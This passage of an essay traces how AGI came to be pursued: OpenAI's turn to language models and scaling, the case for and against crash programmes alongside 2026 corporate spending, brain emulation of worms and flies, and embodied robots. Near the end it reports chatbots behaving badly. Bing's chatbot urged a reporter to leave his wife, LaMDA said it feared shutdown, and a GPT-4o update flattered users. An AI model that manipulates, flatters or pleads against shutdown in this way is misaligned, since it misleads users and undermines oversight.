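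OpenAI (2015) was less blunt in its launch announcement that December. The founders wrote that current systems were impressive but narrow, and that people would "keep whittling away at their constraints" until, in the extreme case, AI matched humans on virtually every intellectual task. This describes the incremental route, though the founders had privately chosen the deliberate one. The announcement is consistent with their emails if it concerned pace and the emails concerned aim. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said openly that it would "attempt to directly build" AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed.

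Fortune (2025) reports that some academics regard the companies' talk of AGI, including their warnings, as a strategy for capturing attention. That may be true of some recent announcements, but Altman's 2015 message to Musk was not meant for the public.

### Counting the projects

Many organisations besides DeepMind and OpenAI were working on AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) aimed to count every active AGI project, using journals, conference proceedings, websites and news articles, and found 45 in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Nearly all of the increase came from a wider search, which also raised the count for 2017 to 70. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020. Both surveys give lower bounds,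 because the researchers relied on published information and, in 2020, searched mainly in English. The 2020 survey also excluded the many organisations that professed a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

Most of the projects were small or medium-sized, and the largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. The four largest in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two Swiss academic projects to model the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The survey included the brain projects because it counts a computer model of a brain as a form of AGI. Only nine of the 72 projects had identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and inferred that no government was then aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

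By 2020 dozens of groups wanted to build general AI, but very few had produced anything close to it. A working method and the money to apply it were scarcer than the desire to build it.

By the mid-2020s, the main organizations pursuing AGI were rich companies. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 survey of expert opinion, noted that some leading developers had become more explicit about AGI as their ultimate goal. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who opposes building AGI, listed DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as companies founded specifically to develop it, and thought that Meta and Microsoft were now on much the same path. Google had accepted the goal earlier, when it bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $625 million. In *Who's Involved?*, Aguirre quotes Hassabis as saying that under the agreement DeepMind would keep pursuing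 general AI.

### How OpenAI came to bet on language models

The Transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, came from a group with more ordinary aims than building general AI. According to Google DeepMind, Google Brain started in 2011 to explore how modern AI could transform Google's products. Its work included machine translation, and its researchers invented the Transformer in 2017. A Transformer can relate each word in a passage directly to the others, and during training it can process all the words at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. A year later OpenAI, which had deliberately set out to build general AI, put the design to another use in its first GPT model. Incremental development had therefore supplied an essential part of OpenAI's effort.

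OpenAI's contribution was mainly a decision about scale. In its account of events, published in reply to Musk's lawsuit (OpenAI, 2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless and told them to announce $1 billion. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and just over $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 the founders began calculating how much compute AGI might require and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year.

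The reasoning appears in an email in the archive, which attributes 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. A large cluster of computers used to let a team run more experiments at once, but it could not make a single big one faster. This advantage was small, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Money mattered much more once one experiment could use the whole cluster. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever explained that the company was creating a new legal structure, in particular to raise more capital for building AGI.

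OpenAI's founders committed to scale before language. In February 2016, Musk wondered why researchers were taking so long to give machines a grasp of concepts. Sutskever answered that other problems would remain even after concepts were solved, and neither man mentioned predicting text. In 2018 OpenAI was still putting a great deal of compute into a program that played the video game Dota 2, and it was also training a robotic hand.

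In February 2019, OpenAI used GPT-2 to test whether a model trained only to predict text would also learn other tasks. The model had 1.5 billion adjustable values and was trained on about eight million web pages. The researchers hoped it would be general, but they did not choose its abilities one by one. When they added "TL;DR" to the end of an article, the model wrote a rough summary. It could also translate a little French into English, which surprised the team because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages from the training data. OpenAI held back the full model for nine months because it feared misuse.

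The case for building something much larger came from measurements that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020. They showed that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as compute rises. If *L* is the loss and *C* the compute, and the developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more training, then *L* is proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. That is a small gain for so much compute, but the same curve had held across an enormous range of compute, so a company could estimate the improvement before paying for it.

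The formula for loss could not be used to predict which abilities would come with a lower loss, because it contains nothing about particular skills such as arithmetic. GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Nobody had set out to build a model that could add, but GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly nearly every time, whereas a smaller version with 13 billion adjustable values did so only about half the time.

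Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had improved GPT-3 by training it on people's ratings of its answers, and developers could already pay to use similar models. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which let people use such a model through a simple chat page, and called it a research preview. A million people signed up within five days. Members of the team later said they had not expected anything like it. Five months after the launch, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, and Hassabis told the staff they needed to work faster.

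OpenAI's founders explicitly chose to pursue a general system, which was a decision in the first of the three senses. The abilities to translate and do arithmetic emerged without anyone choosing them, and the public's enthusiasm was unexpected. That enthusiasm also changed the sources of funding, with much of the money from 2023 coming from customers who wanted help with emails and software, and from investors who hoped to profit from those customers.

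Similar models would probably have appeared even if nobody had wanted AGI. Google Brain, which had products in mind, also built large language models, including LaMDA and PaLM. But Google didn't release a chatbot to the general public until after ChatGPT had shown the demand, so the technology might have arrived a few years later if OpenAI's founders hadn't set out to build AGI.

### Objections to the goal

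Altman thought that somebody was bound to build general AI. Several critics reply that AGI is only a goal some people have chosen, and that researchers could choose another. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) describes six traps in setting research goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different aims and believe that they agree. Another is "generality debt", in which developers call a system general and so put off saying what it is for and how anyone would know that it works. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose pursuing several specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

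Disagreement over whether AGI already exists illustrates the first of these complaints. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told a podcaster that AGI had already been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, reported that recent research papers said AGI had not been achieved and proposed new ways of measuring it.

Defenders of the goal can point to GPT-3. In 2020 it outperformed specialised programs on very few tasks, so a laboratory that had to justify each project by a specific use might well have turned it down. OpenAI's researchers wanted generality and found the uses later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that "follow written instructions on any text task" is already a specific goal, and that researchers can test it without referring to human-level intelligence. That seems right, but research towards that goal would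 have looked a lot like OpenAI's.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the DAIR institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher criticism. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a DAIR web page about their 2024 paper, they ask how AGI became a dominant goal. In the paper, they trace much of the motivation to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, and trace those movements to Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which safety protocols can be developed.

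Some historical evidence supports the first link. Hassabis introduced his company at the Singularity Summit while seeking money from Thiel, and in the emails, founders of OpenAI worry about AGI in terms familiar from Bostrom's writing. But McCarthy and Minsky proposed machines with the full range of human intelligence in 1955, decades before most of these movements had names. An idea's origins are also a poor guide to its merits. Someone could reject eugenics and still want AGI to cure diseases, and someone who had never heard of transhumanism could build a system that concentrates power. The claims about harm need evidence about the systems themselves, and they could be correct even if the genealogy is wrong.

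The critics are right that AGI is a chosen goal, but the technology would not necessarily stop if its builders gave up that goal, because customers buy general models for particular tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter mentioned AGI 12 times, and Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the company's 2026 principles give it much less emphasis. The models have nonetheless continued to become more general.

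### When a crash programme would work

Altman borrowed the name of the Manhattan Project for a team of ten people. A government could organise something much closer to the original, and Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, worked out when that would help. They start from a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. If progress requires a series of theoretical ideas, each of which depends on the last, hiring another thousand scientists won't speed it up much.

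A problem's surface area, meaning how much of it people can work on at once, can grow over time, as it did with the atomic bomb. Levin and Maas argue that in 1932 the American government could have spent 40% of national income on military uses of nuclear physics and still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into pieces, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosive charges. Separate teams could then work on each piece, so spending more money could speed up the work.

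Levin and Maas call this stage a runway. Researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and the remaining questions are clear enough for a huge engineering project to answer. Levin and Maas allow such a project about three and a half years, as for the atomic bomb, or at most eight, as for the moon landing. Without it, the same work would take a decade or more.

For AGI, they describe three scenarios. In the first, a runway will appear, but only after researchers do more basic science. In the second, the field is already on the runway, but most people don't realise it. If simply enlarging models like GPT-3 were enough, for example, AGI might come with GPT-5 or GPT-12, and a rich state could get there well before OpenAI. In the third, one last discovery that costs almost nothing to apply suddenly makes existing machines intelligent, so there is never a runway and a crash programme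 would have nothing to speed up.

In 2020 they thought the first scenario was the most likely, largely because of how informed people were behaving. Almost no leading researcher claimed to have a full plan for AGI. Five technology companies each had more than $10 billion a year for research and development, yet no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion a year. There were also no credible rumours of a secret state project.

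The main danger, on this theory, is that governments might race to build AGI. As long as leaders think that no amount of money would get them to AGI soon, they lose little by cooperating with other countries. Once they think a well-funded sprint could succeed, each can reason that its rival could sprint too. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by sprinting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Governments that never wanted AGI for aggressive reasons might start a programme to avoid coming second, with the dangers that a race brings.

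The change could be abrupt. A sprint is worth starting when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *C* is the cost of the sprint, *V* is the value of being first, and *p* is how much the sprint raises a country's chance of being first. If leaders value being first at $10 trillion and the sprint costs $130 billion a year for four years, or $520 billion in all, the threshold for *p* is 5.2%. In the 1932 example, *p* was practically zero, whatever the budget. A few good papers could raise *p* past the threshold within months, even if nobody's ambitions had changed.

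But *p* measures the improvement over what would have happened anyway. If a country's own companies are already likely to build general AI first, its government gains much less by sprinting. Levin and Maas gave little attention to this possibility because they expected that only states could afford to try.

### A sprint before the runway

A government can also misjudge how close it is to building general AI. Levin and Maas give the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993. They describe its goal as what we would now call AGI. This slightly overstates its ambition, because its best-known projects were a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. But its planners did expect to combine advances in chips, vision,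 speech and reasoning into a broad machine intelligence, and they did not succeed.

Competition helped to launch the American programme. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for intelligent computers, and American officials feared being left behind. Both programmes disappointed their backers. As Levin and Maas's reasoning implies, a state can copy a rival's crash programme even when neither is at a point where a large push would greatly speed up progress.

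But Strategic Computing was a tiny test of crash programmes. American GDP was a little over $4 trillion in the mid-1980s, so $100 million a year was about 0.002% of it. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at around 0.4%, which would have been about $17 billion a year. Even that would not have bought the missing hardware. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 16 months, as Kurzweil later calculated for recent decades, it grows about 80-million-fold in the 35 years from 1985 to GPT-3. Spending 170 times as much would have closed very little of that gap.

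### The spending of 2026

Levin and Maas thought a programme costing 0.4% of American GDP, or about $80 billion a year in 2020, was "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". American GDP is now roughly $32 trillion, so the same share comes to about $130 billion. Four companies each planned more capital spending than that for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

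| Programme or company | Annual spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, mid-1980s | $0.1 billion | 0.002% |
| Manhattan-scale sprint, at 2026 GDP | $130 billion | 0.4% |
| Meta, 2026 plan | up to $145 billion | 0.45% |
| Microsoft, 2026 plan | about $170 billion | 0.53% |
| Alphabet, 2026 plan | up to $205 billion | 0.64% |
| Amazon, 2026 plan | about $220 billion | 0.69% |
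| The four companies together | up to $740 billion | 2.3% |

The corporate figures include much besides AI. Amazon builds warehouses, Meta needs computers to choose advertisements, and all four own offices and buy equipment for ordinary cloud services. Some of the spending is outside the United States. Many of the AI chips are used only to run existing models for customers, not to train new ones. A rough correction is to subtract the roughly $150 billion the same companies spent in 2023, before most of the AI construction. That leaves $590 billion, or about four and a half times the Manhattan share. But the figures also omit some AI spending, because capital spending excludes salaries and electricity.

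Aguirre wrote in 2025 that the resources going into AI equalled a dozen Manhattan Projects, though the multiple depends on the measure. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or over $30 billion in today's prices, so the four companies' planned spending for a single year would cover about 20 of them. The multiple is smaller as a share of national income, but on either measure Levin and Maas were wrong about what companies could afford.

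By their reasoning, this spending is evidence of a runway. They had treated the lack of big investment in 2020 as a sign that well-informed people saw no way to use the money, and they wrote that a laboratory suddenly attracting vastly greater funding would probably have found a way. But DARPA was well informed too. A company may also build a data centre simply because it expects to rent it out, and if selling programming help covers the cost, the owner needs no opinion about AGI. The spending shows that investors expect AI to be profitable, and they could be right even if there is no runway to human-level AI.

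Levin and Maas also listed signals that do not depend on investors' beliefs, and most of these now point to a runway. One is a "production function", a measured relationship between developers' inputs and their results, and the scaling curves come close to one. Another is that progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights, and it largely has. Researchers can also work on several promising approaches in parallel, including larger models, better data and more practice on difficult tasks. Software gives quick feedback, although the largest training runs take months.

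The weak point of a sprint to AGI is the roadmap. Levin and Maas thought a sprint would need a goal about as clear as detonating a bomb, but people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In August 2025, Altman said GPT-5 was missing "many things quite important", such as the ability to keep learning after its release (*'It's missing something'*, Guardian, 2025). In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, described by Fortune the same year, more than three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the same about scaling up language models.

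That survey looks less convincing now. Since then, models developed from the same approaches have proved new theorems and carried out projects lasting days. Scaling alone did not achieve this, since developers also added new training methods, but these were the sort of challenges that Levin and Maas expected a large number of well-paid computer scientists to solve. The field may already have been on the runway in 2020, or very near it. If so, the companies found this out by gradually spending more and seeing that it worked, and nobody had to recognise the runway in advance.

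### What more money would buy

Genewein and colleagues give figures that can be used to estimate roughly how much a new crash programme could add to what the companies are doing. They estimate that each year the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these make "effective compute" grow 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, or 11.25-fold, a year. They round this to ten and stress that each factor is uncertain.

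If a developer suddenly multiplies its budget by *k*, it jumps to where the trend would have taken it after *t* years, where 11.25*ᵗ* = *k*, so *t* = ln *k* / ln 11.25. Doubling the budget gains about three and a half months, and multiplying it by ten gains about eleven months. If investment would otherwise have stopped growing, the remaining trend is only 4.5-fold a year, and multiplying the budget by ten gains about 18 months.

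The estimate could be too low, because extra money also pays for researchers and experiments, which should improve the methods faster. It could be too high, because chip factories and power stations take years to build and a sudden order would mostly raise prices. Effective compute is also an input, so a one-year lead in compute may not bring human-level AI a year closer. Still, these numbers make it hard to justify the speedup of many years that the Manhattan comparison suggests.

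A sprint could have sped up development much more in 2020. Levin and Maas cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-3 cost $12 million, less than the combined cost of the missiles on one fully loaded F-35 and the pilot's helmet. An $80 billion budget would have been more than 6,000 times as large. By the same formula, spending all of it on compute would have given a lead of about 3.6 years. Nvidia sold less than $7 billion of data-centre products that year, so a government could not have spent that much, but even a small part of the money would have put it well ahead of everyone else.

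Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-scale effort as 10 to 100 times larger than existing projects. Ten times Alphabet's planned spending is now about $2 trillion a year, which is over 6% of American GDP and 16 times the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. No government is likely to pay that in peacetime, but one could combine the existing projects. A single project with the budgets of all four companies would spend about 3.4 times as much as Amazon, which by the formula would save around six months. Deciding to spend heavily could have saved years when almost nobody was doing so, but would save months now that several companies are.

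### What governments have done

As its first recommendation in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission defined AGI ambitiously, as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It offered little evidence that China was running such a programme.

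Congress had not funded the proposal by the end of 2025, and the American government mostly helped companies to build. In January 2025 President Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to put up to $500 billion of private money into data centres over four years. In July he ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. In November he launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose was to use the energy department's computers and data for scientific discovery, and it did not set AGI as a goal.

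Other governments' plans were smaller or had different aims. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. That is about a tenth of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026. China's AI Plus plan, published that August, focused on putting AI into factories, public services and consumer products. Neither plan is the sprint that Levin and Maas feared. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested in 2020 that governments might matter mainly as regulators of private AGI work, and governments have largely left AGI development to companies.

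States still have powers that companies lack. The American commission also wanted the defence department to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Even a rich company may wait years for a connection to the electricity grid or for the large transformers that a data centre needs. A government can move that company to the front of the queue, which might save more time than another $100 billion would.

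## Copying the human mind on purpose

Faster grid connections would help a company train more capable models, but would not make them more like people. Researchers who want a human-like mind have tried other methods, such as copying a brain one cell at a time or raising a robot as if it were a child. Developers have also, sometimes unintentionally, produced programs that merely talk like people.

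### Ability and likeness

Claude Fable 5.2 is close to human level in much intellectual work without having a human-like mind. It can design an operating system and solve open problems in physics, but it never had a childhood, its developer can run many copies of it at once, and its artificial neurons have little in common with living ones. A perfect copy of a two-year-old's brain would be human-like but far below human level, because a two-year-old cannot do any job.

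Consciousness can also exist without many human abilities. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi listed abilities that a conscious machine would not need. Some people with damage to the front of the brain show little emotion but still experience sights and sounds much as others do. Infants and monkeys have no language. People absorbed in a demanding task stop reflecting on themselves but remain conscious. By this reasoning, a machine could be conscious but able to do very little.

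Koch and Tononi also proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description. No program came close to passing in 2008. Language models now describe pictures routinely, yet few people take that as proof that they are conscious. Koch and Tononi have since argued that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, regardless of the program it runs, because of how its circuits are connected. Many researchers dispute their theory. If it is right, even a perfect copy of someone's brain on such a computer could have that person's skills and manner but no experience.

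Brooks expected machines to become capable and humanlike at the same time. In the same report, he wrote that machines would eventually have cognition and consciousness recognisably similar to ours, and that he dreamed of a robot people would feel bad about switching off. Companies don't need a robot like that for work such as accounting.

### How to copy a brain

Brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and running a computer model of it detailed enough to behave essentially as the original would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for doing this, and researchers still use its distinction between emulation and simulation. Suppose a brain's state is *x*, and a rule *f* combines *x* with sensory input *I* to give the next state, *f*(*I*, *x*). A second rule turns the state into behaviour. A computer model has its own state *X* and rule *F*. The model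 simulates the brain if the same inputs lead to the same behaviour, by whatever means, but emulates it only if *F* also updates the state in the same way as *f*, apart from how the two label their states.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to show how imitating a person differs from emulating their brain. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would contain the memory itself or report that it had none.

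Technicians first preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought the images would have to distinguish blocks of tissue measuring 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. A human brain occupies about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, or roughly 10²¹ such blocks. At one byte per block, the images would fill a billion one-terabyte drives.

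Software then has to turn the images into a model. It lines up the slices, fills in damaged patches, traces each fibre from one slice to the next and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. It must also infer each neuron's type and each synapse's strength from the images. The computer then uses a mathematical model of the neuron to calculate how each cell responds to its neighbours from moment to moment. It also simulates a body and surroundings so that the copy can see and move.

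Engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it thinks, much as a monk could copy a Greek manuscript knowing only the letters, not the language. Kurzweil instead expected engineers to extract the brain's principles first. But emulation works only if there is a level of detail below which little affects behaviour. Computers have such a level, so a program that emulates an old games console can represent the stored bits and ignore the currents in the wires. Turbulent fluids do not, because small eddies alter the large ones. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that for brains the level lies between the firing of single neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

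Sandberg and Bostrom also considered who would pay for each part of brain emulation. Ordinary customers pay for faster computers, and research funding pays for better microscopes. A few tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and working out from an image how a synapse functions, had hardly any other use and needed the most support. Small choices made for other reasons could therefore produce much of the technology for brain emulation, but probably not all of it.

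### Worms, flies and mice

Researchers have mapped the wiring of small animals and can record the activity of some of their neurons. The table gives Zanichelli and colleagues' account of what researchers had achieved by 2025, with rounded neuron counts.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All | About half | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
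| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | About 160,000 | All | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | A tiny sample | Simplified simulations near full scale, without a wiring map |

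Research on the worm shows how little can be learned from a wiring map alone. A map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. Brooks pointed out in 2017 that biologists had known the worm's 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections for about thirty years. Hundreds of people had studied them, yet the OpenWorm project, which was trying to simulate the animal from the bottom up, said it was not yet halfway done. Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models have improved since then, but that no recording of a whole nervous system in action has captured more than 90% of its neurons.

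In March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. According to Carboncopies, a brain emulation group, Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies responded by calling for agreed standards.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain model came from earlier research and has about 140,000 neurons, all with the same properties. Its builders set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the program activates its taste neurons, calculates the brain's response over 15 milliseconds, and reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from brain to body. Separate controllers,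 trained to imitate real flies, turn those signals into leg movements. The virtual fly barely responds to what it sees, and it doesn't learn or get hungry.

A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington then showed that a walking virtual body is little evidence of an accurately copied brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to the virtual body of a fly and trained a network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. An outside researcher suggested that anyone making such a model should also try it with randomly connected neurons. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that his company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

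The fly's feeding and grooming are better evidence, because earlier work had produced those responses from the wiring without a trained body. Even so, Mineault concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly. He wrote after enthusiasts posted videos of a fly's brain playing computer games. The maker of one video admitted that the brain had learned a single music track and that this learning did not carry over to other tracks. The videos followed the September release of a new map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has over 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

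Mammal brains are much harder to map, but the cost is falling quickly. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, recalls a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and that checking the map alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. He now sees a path to doing it in about five years for $100 million, thanks to better microscopy, coloured protein labels and AI that traces neurons. At that price, about $1.40 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost around $120 billion, a little over half of what Amazon planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

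Even with enough money, researchers would still have to find out how the neurons behave. Technicians can take years to photograph a dead brain, but they have to record neural activity while the subject is alive, using instruments that must not do too much damage. Nobody can yet reliably infer function from structure. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years. Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades, a timescale that seems more realistic.

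### A billion-euro attempt

Europe has already tried to speed up brain simulation with public money. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and in 2009 he said that simulating a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union pursued related goals through the Human Brain Project, launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. The project's planners wanted to combine what neuroscientists knew in a simulation of the human brain, which they hoped would also help medicine and computing.

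In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining that the plan was too narrow and threatening a boycott. The project changed its leadership and shifted its emphasis towards shared tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers with brain-inspired chips, and models of individual patients' brains that doctors were testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. But it had not simulated a human brain in anything like the detail Markram had promised. Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex, and the team had inferred most of the wiring from statistical rules.

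The project therefore resembles DARPA's effort of the 1980s, a big push made before researchers knew which problems to spend the money on. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that extra funding would scale up scanning and computing fairly easily but would do less to fill gaps in the understanding of neurons. They had also thought brain emulation had one advantage over AI because its goal was well defined. AI had no clear measure of how far away success was, but it has come much closer to human level.

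Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Some of them may only want to understand dementia, but none could copy a human brain without knowing they were doing so.

### A body and a childhood

Brooks wanted to build a mind by giving it a body. He modelled his robots of the late 1980s on insects. The best known, Genghis, walked on six legs using simple local rules for lifting and swinging each leg, with no central plan. Real flies work partly in this way. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, on a wiring map published in June 2026, reports that local circuits often control a movement without a single command centre in the brain.

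In 1993 Brooks moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid one, Cog, which had a head, a torso and two arms but no legs. His team argued that human thought depends on having a human body and growing up among other people. They therefore planned for Cog to develop as an infant does, learning to look, reach and respond to a carer before attempting anything harder. Cog learned to turn towards sounds, point at things it saw and turn a crank, but it never got much beyond the infant stage, and the project ended in the early 2000s. In 2017 Brooks wrote that he had always been motivated by the goal of building machines that live in the world as beings do. He added that research on such machines had stalled and that people might not be clever enough to succeed.

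In 2008 he said that any true AGI would need to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language as well as a four-year-old, handle things as well as a six-year-old and understand people as well as an eight-year-old. He thought this could take 10 years or 100.

Current models can name far more kinds of object in photographs than a toddler can, and GPT-6 Astra can navigate a computer by looking at the screen. But a toddler can learn a new kind of object from very few examples. Models surpassed four-year-olds in language years ago, but they needed exposure to far more of it. A four-year-old has heard perhaps tens of millions of words, while developers train leading models on trillions.

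Dexterity is the clearest failure. In 2024 Google DeepMind used thousands of human demonstrations to train a two-armed robot to tie shoelaces. A six-year-old learns to do this after some practice, and can also button a coat and cut out a paper star. Brooks argued in 2025 that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by watching videos of people, because video doesn't record touch. Fable 5.2 is much better than its predecessor at controlling a simulated robot, but that is still far from a six-year-old's ability to handle everyday objects.

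Social understanding is harder to judge. By 2024, GPT-4 matched or beat adults on written tests of what a character falsely believes, though it was poor at identifying embarrassing remarks. An eight-year-old also reads faces, takes turns in a game and remembers who broke a promise last week. Doing well on written stories is weak evidence that a model would manage all of this in a playground.

The models do a great deal of skilled adult work without a six-year-old's manual dexterity, so Brooks was wrong to make all four abilities a condition of human-level AI as defined here. His list is a better test for a robot with a human-like mind. The models also had no childhood. Companies may still have commercial reasons to build human-shaped bodies, since stairs, doors and tools are made to fit people. They have much less reason to give robots an infancy, because most customers want a robot that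 works on the day it arrives.

### Seeming to be a person

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked with the Cog team and thought a conscious robot was possible in principle, but in a 2019 essay he argued against making one. He wrote that the world already has plenty of conscious people and needs intelligent tools. He also argued that an artificial agent its owner could copy and restore would have little to fear from punishment or death, so nobody could hold it to a promise as they would a person. He objected to giving tools a human manner because users would credit them with understanding they lacked. In 2023 he called for criminal penalties for making "counterfeit people".

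Dennett asked designers to leave out both independence and the appearance of being a person. Customers have since shown that they want independence by giving AI agents jobs that last days. But an agent can do such a job without sounding like a friend, so Dennett's case against imitation doesn't depend on keeping every AI a passive tool.

In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was then running Microsoft AI, argued that an AI that seems conscious would not emerge by accident, because somebody would have to engineer it. He set aside whether a machine could really be conscious. The features he thought would make one seem so included fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims about its own experience, a sense of self, and goals that it pursues independently. He thought developers could combine all these within two or three years, mostly with existing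 methods. Since companies could choose not to build such an AI, he wanted them to refuse. Otherwise, he expected, many people would believe in the illusion and campaign for the machines' rights.

The main objection is that training can produce some of his ingredients without anyone intending it. People have written diaries, love letters and pleas for their lives, and a network that learns to predict human writing learns to produce these too. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that its LaMDA model was sentient after it told him that it feared being switched off. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft, which had wanted a search assistant, limited the length of conversations within days.

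Further training can unintentionally make a model more ingratiating. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. The company thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which was meant to reward answers people liked and so could also reward flattery.

Suleyman could reply that a loving sentence falls far short of his full list. Bing's chatbot kept no memory between conversations and had no projects of its own. But developers have good commercial reasons to add those features, since customers dislike repeating themselves and will pay for an assistant that keeps working while they sleep. A company could engineer everything on Suleyman's list this way, one useful feature at a time, without ever deciding to build something that seems conscious.

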